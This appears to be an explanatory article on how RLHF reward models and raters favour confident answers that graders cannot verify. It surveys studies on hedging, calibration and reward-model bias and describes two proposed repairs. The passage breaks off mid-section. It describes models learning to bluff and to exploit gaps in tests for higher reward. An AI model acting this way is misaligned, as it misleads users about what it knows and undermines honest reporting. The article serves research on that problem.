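# Rewarding confident answers that graders cannot check in AI training

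## How do raters' judgments train a model, and when can an answer not be checked?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. It first learns from a huge body of writing which piece tends to come next. This makes the model fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question may not be a useful answer, so developers train the model again. A grader (a person, another AI model or an ordinary program) scores the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

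Graders often have to score answers whose truth they cannot judge. A question is *unverifiable* when its grader cannot check the answer with the time, knowledge and evidence available, even if somebody else could. Graders must then base their scores on what they can see, such as fluency, detail and a confident tone. If they like confidence, training may produce a model that bluffs, meaning that it gives confident answers without adequate grounds because those answers score well. Such training might make the model less accurate, or it might leave accuracy unchanged and only make the model's ignorance harder to see. What developers should reward instead depends heavily on which of these happens.

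### From two answers to one score

Suppose developers ask a model, "Can a patient who takes lithium also take ibuprofen?" and collect two answers. Answer A is a plain yes, on the grounds that ibuprofen is an ordinary painkiller. Answer B opens with "I'm not sure", adds that ibuprofen may raise the level of lithium in the blood, and recommends asking a pharmacist. B is better because ibuprofen can push lithium to toxic levels. But B contains a hedge (wording that signals doubt), and a rater with two minutes and no medical training could easily pick A.

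Each comparison becomes one record of preference data, containing the question, the two answers, and the rater's pick. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. That is plausible when they are judging a clumsy paragraph, but much less so when they are judging a claim about a drug interaction. Lambert also points out that the winning answer is only better than its rival, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a simple choice between the two before training. The record doesn't show whether the rater chose an answer for its facts or its tone.

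Developers then fit a reward model to these records. A reward model is a second model, which takes a question and an answer and returns one number. The standard way to get numbers out of comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

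Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training algorithm does this by minimising $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the pairs. If raters choose the confident answer in 70% of comparisons like the lithium one, the fit is best when the formula also gives 70%, which happens at a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90% majority a gap of about 2.2.

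This calculation does not measure whether an answer is true. The gap is 0.85 whether 70% of raters looked up the answer and found A correct or just liked the way A sounds. The formula does not inherently favour confidence either, and would have rewarded hedged answers if the raters had preferred them.

The formula contains only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question changes no prediction. For this reason, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes, the scores of such a reward model have meaning only within one prompt, and nobody can read a score of 2 as a probability that the answer is right. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, slides that accompany Lambert's textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the qualities that a reward model compresses into a single score. An answer that loses a little on honesty and gains more on apparent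 helpfulness therefore scores higher, and nobody can tell from the score that this happened.

### From the score to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human judgments, then trains a language model to raise the reward model's score. The classic example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and trained the model in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, which the team used to train GPT-3 by imitation on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked outputs sampled from the models, and the team trained a reward model to predict those rankings, using 33,000 prompts. Finally, the team trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts, using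 only the reward model's scores and no human labels. The reward model therefore applied whatever it had learned from the contractors to answers that none of them had read.

The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers. They also listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining faults, so the training had not simply made it more assertive.

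Three algorithms do most of the work of turning judgments into changes in the language model:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Ouyang's team used, scores fresh answers, compares each score with a second network's forecast of it, and makes better-than-forecast answers more probable, in steps of limited size.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model and works straight from the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
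- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the forecasting network. It draws several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the average of the group.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the dominant choice for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose a group holds two confident answers and two hedged ones, and the reward model scores the confident ones 0.85 higher. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, so it makes the confident answers more likely and the hedged ones less likely. In its original form, it also divides by the spread of the group's scores. If only tone affects the scores, a gap of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as a gap of 0.85.

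Optimisation can also exaggerate a preference. Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model. The model that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies the original odds of A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With a reward gap of 0.85 and $\beta = 1$, even odds become 7 to 3, which matches the raters' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, they become roughly 4,800 to 1. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a strongly optimised model would still almost never give the hedged answer, even though three in ten raters preferred it.

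Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers have found substitutes. One is an AI judge, a language model that receives the question, the answers and often a list of criteria, and returns a choice or a score. It costs less than a person, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own output. Some developers reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, which works unless the majority is wrong, in which case training reinforces the error.

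The other substitute, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces opinion with a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with a stored solution, or runs code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that such a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, but needs a task it can verify. Much of what people ask can't be verified this way. Open-ended text generation made up 45.6% of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model and brainstorming another 11.2%, while questions to be answered from a supplied text made up 2.6%. Developers therefore mix the methods. Seed1.5-Thinking, one of the reasoning models in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, learned from verifiers on checkable tasks and from a learned reward model on open-ended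 ones. This split is sensible, but it means that the learned reward model scores the answers that are hardest to check.

### Four reasons why a grader cannot check

Some answers can be checked, but not by the person grading them. A pharmacist could settle the lithium question in a minute, but the rater in the example could not. Raters' working conditions suggest that this is common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the non-profit TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, conducted between April and July 2025. Of those who had an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey recruited through social media and worker networks and included content moderators and search raters,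 so the figures are a rough guide to the conditions of people who compare chatbot answers. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives a more direct case. It relays a December 2024 TechCrunch report that Google had told an outsourcing firm to stop letting contractors who rated its Gemini model skip prompts outside their expertise.

AI graders run into the same limit. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, gave reward models and AI judges pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, these graders picked the correct answer between 53% and 63% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Claude 3.5, which did best on GPQA, reached 86% on mathematics problems. Those systems are two years old and current ones know far more science, so these scores are out of date. But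 a grader can probably still be reliable on one subject and close to guessing on another, while giving verdicts just as readily on both.

In other cases expertise would not help, because the grader never sees the evidence. Anyone who has a contract can easily check how much notice it requires, but even a lawyer cannot do so without seeing it. Ouyang and colleagues' checkers did have the evidence for what the paper called closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a passage, where the output should contain nothing that is absent from the input. They could compare the two, and they found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. Without the passage, they could not have identified those inventions. Someone grading an AI agent's report on a long job has the same problem if they receive the report without the logs.

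Evidence can refute some claims but not confirm them, such as the claim that a function sorts every list correctly. One badly sorted list disproves this, but even after a thousand correctly sorted lists, the function could fail on the next. A mathematical proof could settle the matter, but RLVR for code normally relies on tests. So even a program that grades without fatigue or bias toward a certain tone will have a false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts as right. A model in training can learn to exploit whatever the tests leave out.

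Finally, there may be no known or agreed answer to check against. The question "Is there life elsewhere in the Milky Way?" has a true answer that nobody knows, while "Which of these two poems is better?" may not have one. Raters' liking for a poem is a large part of what it means for the poem to be good, so a reward model that captures it is working as intended. But their liking for a confident yes about life in the Milky Way is no evidence that the answer is true, and the reward model receives both judgments in the same format.

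### Right answers and confident errors

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. *Abstention* is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and it counts as not correct. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct, so calibration can be judged only over many answers. *Apparent knowledge* is how knowledgeable an answer looks to a grader, whether or not it is right. The essay *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF trains models to produce apparent knowledge because raters reward it. How much raters actually reward it is an empirical question.

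Two imaginary models, each given the same 100 questions, show how far these measures can come apart.

| | Bluffing model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Confident wrong answers | 40 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 25 |
| Confidence attached to each answer | 90% | 80% |
| Share of its answers that are right | 60% | 80% |

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, so a ranking that counts only right answers would place them equal. The bluffing model makes 25 more confident errors than the cautious one, and its stated confidence is 30 points too high. The cautious model is calibrated on the answers it gives, but calibration alone would not be enough. A model that answered all 100 questions with 60% confidence and got 60 right would also be perfectly calibrated, yet its users could not tell which 40 answers to distrust.

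Suppose the two models are right on the same 60 questions and wrong on the same 15. On the remaining 25, one gives a confident wrong answer and the other abstains. A grader who can check the answers sees 25 errors from one model and 25 honest admissions of ignorance from the other. Even that grader needs a scoring rule that penalizes errors, since a rule that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else would score the two models equally. A grader who cannot check sees 25 specific, assured answers and 25 admissions of ignorance. If 70% of such graders choose the assured answer, the fitted reward gap is again 0.85, but here it comes entirely from wrong answers.

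## What do people reward when they cannot check an answer?

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested two rival ideas about how confidence affects people's trust in human advisers. Under the confidence heuristic, people assume that a confident adviser is knowledgeable. Under the calibration hypothesis, confidence helps only while it matches the adviser's record, and backfires once people see confident mistakes.

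In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, participants assigned probabilities to ten-pound weight bands, saw an adviser's guess and stated confidence, and could then revise those probabilities. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set confidence and accuracy separately. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always two to four bands off, and participants learned the true weight after each one. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility.

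Confident advisers who were wrong got the worst ratings, averaging 2.23, while hesitant advisers who were equally wrong averaged 2.84. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones got slightly higher ratings (4.00 against 3.67). Influence was measured by how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for full adoption. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), and confidence made no reliable difference to influence.

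The second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out if the adviser had been right. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect guess earned two tickets.

| Feedback | Credibility of confident and hesitant advisers | Influence of confident and hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
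| Free | 3.40 and 3.62 (no reliable difference) | 0.72 and 0.63 (no reliable difference) |
| None | 3.54 and 3.20 | 0.93 and 0.60 |
| For sale | No reliable difference | 0.77 and 0.54 |

Without feedback, participants could not see how accurate the advice was, and accuracy had no detectable effect on either measure. More worryingly, participants who could pay for feedback bought it only 0.63 times out of five on average when their adviser was confident, compared with 1.58 times when the adviser was hesitant. So confidence discouraged the checking that would have shown whether it was justified. Participants who never bought feedback moved much further towards confident advice than hesitant advice (0.83 against 0.42), while buyers moved equally far towards both. But participants chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers may have differed from the others in other ways too.

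A rater who cannot check is like the group without feedback. A rater who could check but would lose paid time doing so is closer to the group that had to buy feedback. But raters score answers, whereas these participants acted on them, and confidence affected actions more than ratings. Confidence raised credibility ratings by about a third of a point when there was no feedback, but had no reliable effect when participants could buy feedback. The influence figures therefore probably overstate how much a confident tone would add to a rater's score. The researchers had also given participants a good reason to defer by telling them that the adviser had seen full-body photographs.

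### Hedges lose, but emphasis does not win

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this question in language models in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They used 2023 systems such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so what they found about the models is now mainly of historical interest. Their results are still some of the most direct evidence on how people respond to a model's wording.

In one trivia game, an AI adviser called Marvin answers questions about the capitals of little-known countries. In the basic version, 25 people in the United States saw 106 questions, each with only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and never the city itself. For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the opening was emphatic, 86% when it was plain, such as "The answer is", and 10% when it was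 hedged.

People evidently read a plain statement as a confident one, so a model can bluff by leaving out its doubts, without ever claiming to be certain. The high level of reliance deserves less weight, because participants had only the wording to go on and the basic version of the task kept no score. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar task with bilingual speakers in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Participants relied on 66% of emphatic openings in English, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they signal less doubt.

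To study preference as well as reliance, Zhou and colleagues also examined four public datasets of paired answers that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters penalised hedging but did not favour emphatic answers over plain ones. Plain answers won 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged answers won 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones.

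The penalty for hedging was small. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the overall shares imply that an answer with a hedge lost about 53% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 in the lithium example. The counts also don't prove that raters disliked the hedge itself. Models may hedge more when their answers are worse in other ways, in which case some of these answers lost for those other reasons. One of the four datasets is also labeled synthetic, so it is weak evidence about human preferences.

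The reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger preference than the datasets contain. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, again with only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the same formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The gap may be so large partly because the reward model was trained on complete answers, not on fragments such as "I think it's". The order of the three scores is more informative than their size, and it agrees with the raters' choices.

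That order may also explain why models favored emphasis over hedging after RLHF, even though raters slightly disliked emphasis. Zhou and colleagues found that the same models produced more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF, but more emphatic phrases than hedges after it. Most of the prompts in this test told the model to express its level of certainty, which discouraged the plain statements that raters liked best. Between emphasis and hedging, the reward model scored emphasis higher. This is only a plausible explanation, because the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested was not the one that OpenAI or Meta had used.

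### Assertive answers and the errors raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) changed the tone of answers themselves. This came closer to separating a confident tone from a better answer, which counting phrases in old datasets cannot do. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with an added instruction that the raters never saw. In one version, the model was told to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. In another, it was told to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. One group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

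| Instruction | Average quality score | Outputs in which raters marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.95 | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 3.75 | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 3.84 | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The quality scores show the same lopsided pattern as the preference datasets. Caution lowered scores by 0.80 points, while assertiveness raised them by only 0.09. Some of that drop came from refusals rather than tone, because the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalised refusal more heavily than any other fault. Refusals probably don't explain the whole drop, since even if each extra one had lowered the score by two points, they would account for only about half of it. The instruction also made some answers less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about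 that and offered to explain ordinary gin instead, which a rater would be right to mark down.

Raters marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of what Hosking and colleagues counted. The researchers had left refusals out of this comparison, and they found that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

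These raters were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so they could have caught many of the errors. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and every search took time. Assertive answers may also have seemed less in need of checking, as the behaviour of Sah's participants suggests, but this is a guess because Hosking and colleagues did not record who looked things up. The true error rates are also uncertain, since the researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each instruction and found errors in roughly 6, 12 and 14 of them. The difference between the assertive and ordinary outputs could easily be chance, but the gap between the errors raters marked and those the researchers found is too large to dismiss as chance.

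Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across all the outputs. The researchers acknowledge that raters may score assertive answers higher, or that good answers may sound more assertive. Earlier in the study, they also found that factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. When raters went through a checklist of errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely. The instructions raters receive therefore partly determine what they reward.

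### What readers infer from wording and length

The best test of wording alone measured people's beliefs. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions were hard enough that most participants had little knowledge to draw on. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

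The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Confidence estimates taken from the models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while those of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations conveyed very little of the information that the internal probabilities held about which answers were likely to be wrong.

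In a second set of experiments, the models worded their answers with low, medium or high confidence and at three lengths. The shortest versions were little more than "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", so the answer stayed fixed while the wording changed. People's confidence rose with the confidence of the wording and with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for long explanations, 0.57 for the shortest). A rater choosing the answer more likely to be correct would presumably respond to the same cues, but these participants estimated probabilities and did not say which answer they preferred.

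The effect depends on how a system displays uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty rating for the model's whole output were slightly less confident in their final answers than people who saw none (4.09 against 4.25). Marking uncertainty on individual word fragments did not reliably lower people's confidence, and those who saw these marks agreed with the AI more.

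An AI answer can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 812 people answered six questions, some with AI advice and some without. Some of them earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The advice made people less willing to say "I don't know" even when it was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. If raters respond the same way, they will pick a winner in many comparisons that they cannot judge.

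When raters cannot check an answer, their choice may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not, because people form a judgment on the spot from whatever the task brings to their attention. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated twice. In about 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

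Ghafouri and colleagues did not test confident wording, so their results show only that ratings are unstable enough for surface cues to matter. Random instability would weaken a bias towards confidence. If half the raters choose by coin toss and the other half pick the confident answer 70% of the time, the overall share is 60%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. Collecting more ratings does not remove the remaining bias, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, and the biased raters all favour confident answers.

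### Is it reasonable to trust a confident answer?

Raters who cannot check an answer need another way to judge it, and confidence is often a sensible choice. Sah and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where advisers expressed the confidence they actually felt, confidence was often correlated with accuracy, though sometimes weakly. Under those conditions, it was reasonable to follow the more confident adviser.

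How much a confident tone reveals depends on how often it accompanies right and wrong answers. Let $c$ be the share of a speaker's right answers that sound confident and $w$ the share of wrong answers that do. Then

$$\text{odds that a confident answer is right} = \text{odds that any answer is right} \times \frac{c}{w}$$

A fairly honest speaker who is right 60% of the time might sound confident on 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The speaker's confident answers would then be right 80% of the time, and the hedged ones 30%. If the speaker learns that hedges are unpopular and removes them from half of the hedged answers at random, confident answers will be right 67.5% of the time. If the speaker removes all the hedges, that figure falls to 60%, the speaker's overall accuracy, and listeners can no longer use tone to tell right answers from wrong ones.

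In this example, the speaker drops hedges at random, so as long as any hedges remain, hedged answers are still right only 30% of the time. A grader who compares the two kinds of answer will find that confident ones are still right more often. The grader's habit of rewarding confidence therefore keeps looking justified, even though it is destroying the information that justified it.

Another problem with preference data is that it compares answers to the same question, while confidence is most useful for deciding which of a speaker's answers to trust across many questions. If one answer is "Nouakchott" and the other is "I think it's Nouakchott", both are equally correct, so choosing the first cannot make the model more accurate and teaches it to leave out the hedge. If the answers name different cities, the more confident one may be more likely to be right, but only if the model still sounds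 more confident when it is more likely to be right.

How well emphatic wording predicts a correct answer varies from model to model. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 53% of emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. If an emphatic and a hedged answer were independent and exactly one was right, it would be the emphatic one about 71% of the time, so the cue had some value in 2023. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it was emphatic. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whatever their wording, so favouring their emphatic answers would not have helped a rater. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2023, that models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. None of these comparisons followed the same model through training, so they do not show that training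 on raters' approval caused the weak link between confidence and quality.

There are still good reasons to expect such an effect. In some of the earlier research that Sah and colleagues discuss, advisers earned a reward when the person they advised got the right answer, so both sides knew the advisers had no reason to exaggerate. Many professional advisers, by contrast, earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. A model trained on raters' approval is rewarded in much the same way. Feedback can correct this incentive, as it did when Sah's participants turned against confident advisers who were wrong. With free feedback in the second experiment, hesitant advisers who were right also scored almost as well as confident ones who were right (4.27 against 4.41). Graders cannot supply this correction when a question is unverifiable.

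Even occasional confident errors can make people worse at using confidence as a cue after the errors stop. In a scored version of the Marvin game, players saw whether each choice had paid off. When Marvin's wording matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was then reliable for the remaining 30. Players made the right choice in 86% of those later rounds. When Marvin had instead hedged on five right answers, players made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds.

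Raters are sometimes right to mark down a hedge. Hedging every answer is as uninformative as sounding confident in every answer, because $c$ and $w$ are again equal, and it also takes up the user's time. Hedges help when they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates then became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a rater who sees a single hedged answer cannot tell whether the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong or hedges all the time.

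## Do reward models learn to favour confident answers?

Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model penalised hedges far more than the raters had, but they tested only one model, on fragments of answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 reward models on complete answers, changing only the confidence attached to each answer.

The researchers used RewardBench, a public set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Before each prompt, they added an instruction to answer and then rate confidence from 0 to 10. They wrote the ratings themselves, picking a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In one test, each reward model scored the same answer twice, once with a high rating and once with a low one. In another, the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer had a high one.

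A good reward model should favour the high rating when the answer is good and the low rating when it is bad. With the instruction in place, all 15 models favoured the high rating more often than not on both kinds of answer. On the worse answers, they favoured it 55% to 94% of the time. The table shows results for six of the models, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Picked the worse answer, no ratings shown | Picked the worse answer when it had the high rating | Favoured a high rating on a worse answer | The same, without the instruction |
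|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8% | 59% | 87% | 53% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 7% | 52% | 82% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 17% | 52% | 94% | 87% |
| Tulu-2-DPO | 25% | 36% | 59% | 62% |
| UltraRM | 32% | 34% | 55% | 48% |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 19% | 27% | 67% | 39% |

The random numbers reduced ArmoRM's accuracy from about 90% to below chance. UltraRM's accuracy barely changed, but it was much lower than ArmoRM's to begin with.

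The last column is a reason not to take the sizes too literally. When the researchers removed the instruction but left the ratings in place, the ratings had much less effect on most of the models' scores, and StableLM favoured low ratings. A very low rating is also odd under a good answer, because "Confidence: 0" amounts to saying the answer is worthless, which is much stronger than "I think". Worse answers in RewardBench are also not always false, since the set covers chat and safety too.

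Reward models probably did not learn this preference directly from raters because, as Leng and colleagues point out, the datasets used to train them generally contain no confidence ratings. The models must have generalised from something else they learned, perhaps that hedged answers are worse or that low confidence generally goes with poor work. A developer who searched the preference data for a bias towards high confidence ratings would therefore find none, even though the finished reward model has one.

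### Two repairs to the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, both built on PPO. The one they call PPO-M changes the reward model before the language model's training begins:

1. Take existing preference pairs, keeping those with a clear difference in quality where the data record one.
2. Add the confidence instruction to each prompt, and make a high-rated and a low-rated copy of both answers.
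3. Train the existing reward model further, so that it scores the better answer higher with a high rating and the worse answer higher with a low rating.
4. Run PPO with the repaired reward model, asking for a confidence rating on a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

The third step uses the same logistic function as ordinary reward modelling. If $R$ is the reward, the algorithm minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(R_{\text{better, high}} - R_{\text{better, low}}\big) - \ln\sigma\big(R_{\text{worse, low}} - R_{\text{worse, high}}\big)$$

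After this repair, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture favoured the high rating on 38% of worse answers, down from 94%. It also favoured the high rating on fewer of the better answers (64%, down from 97%), so it now favoured a low rating on about a third of them. Its ability to pick the better of two unrated answers hardly changed (83% before, 82% after).

The other repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes what happens to its score. The program removes the confidence rating from the answer and has the reward model score the bare answer, giving $\hat r$. It also keeps a running average $m$ of recent scores. With the rating rescaled to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, the final reward is

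$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5) = m + 2s(\hat r - m)$$

The second form shows that higher confidence raises the final reward for answers that score above the running average and lowers it for answers that score below. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a final reward of 3 with full confidence and 1 with none, while an answer that scores 0 gets −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

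This formula has two weaknesses. First, the reward is linear in $s$, so a model does best by claiming full confidence whenever it expects an above-average score and no confidence otherwise, even if its honest confidence is 7 out of 10. Second, the running average mixes scores from different prompts, although scores are comparable only within the same prompt. An answer can beat the average simply because its prompt tends to attract high scores.

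Leng and colleagues tried both repairs on two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The error is the average of those gaps, with larger groups given more weight. The next table shows results for when the models explained their reasoning before answering, as simple averages over six question sets ranging from science exams to school maths. Calibration error is in percentage points.

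| Training | Llama calibration error | Llama accuracy | Mistral calibration error | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.8 | 58.3% | 34.2 | 61.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 29.8 | 64.4% | 33.7 | 63.4% |
| Ordinary PPO, with confidence prompts | 34.8 | 63.9% | 33.3 | 63.8% |
| PPO-M | 25.6 | 66.1% | 27.2 | 63.5% |
| PPO-C | 20.8 | 65.8% | 29.6 | 64.3% |

Both repairs reduced calibration error without lowering average accuracy. The researchers also tested the models without reasoning. Across all conditions, a repaired version had lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in 47 of 48 comparisons.

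PPO-M and PPO-C helped less on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. For Llama this averaged 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.57 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. Llama's confidence ratings were lower overall, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mistral improved from 0.56 to 0.60 with either method. Llama also remained overconfident on school maths problems when it had to answer without writing out its working. It got only about one in ten right, and its calibration error stayed above 80 points with both methods.

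Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Calibration error rose in 11 of 24 comparisons with the starting model and fell in the other 13. The clearer sign of harm is in Llama's results with confidence prompts, where the biased reward model scored the confidence ratings themselves and the error went back up by five points. Mistral shows no such rise. One possible reason, based on the settings in the paper's appendix, is that Mistral was trained with smaller steps and a penalty five times as large for drifting from the starting model.

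Neither repair needs an answer key, which makes both easy to apply but limits them on questions whose answers can't be verified. PPO-M treats the answer raters chose as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C treats a high-scoring answer the same way. In the lithium example, 70% of raters picked the wrong answer because it sounded sure. PPO-M would train the reward model to score that answer even higher if it ended with "Confidence: 10". A reward based on checked correctness would avoid this mistake, but it requires someone who can check the answer.

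### Hedged right answers against flat wrong ones

Reward models have become much better at ranking answers since then, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the bias against answers that express doubt persists. Three of the five reward models they tested came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the Llama-based model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The others were a model from AllenAI and a much weaker one from 2023, built on the older DeBERTa architecture.

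In place of number ratings, they used words. Each answer appeared in a flat version ("The answer is…") and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All the questions had known answers, so the researchers could say how a reward model ought to rank the four possibilities:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

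The order ranks right answers above wrong ones. Among right answers, direct ones rank above hedged ones because they are more useful. Hedged wrong answers rank above confident wrong answers because the hedge warns the reader.

The reward models broke this order for both wrong and right answers. They usually scored a flat error above the same error with a hedge, though the AllenAI model favoured the hedged error 63% of the time on one question set. A hedge should do little harm to a right answer, but adding one cut the share of comparisons in which the right answer beat a flat wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, which was already close to guessing, to 30.6 points for the smallest Skywork model.

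The results for the leaderboard's top model are striking. "After" refers to a repair that Fein and colleagues made to the reward model.

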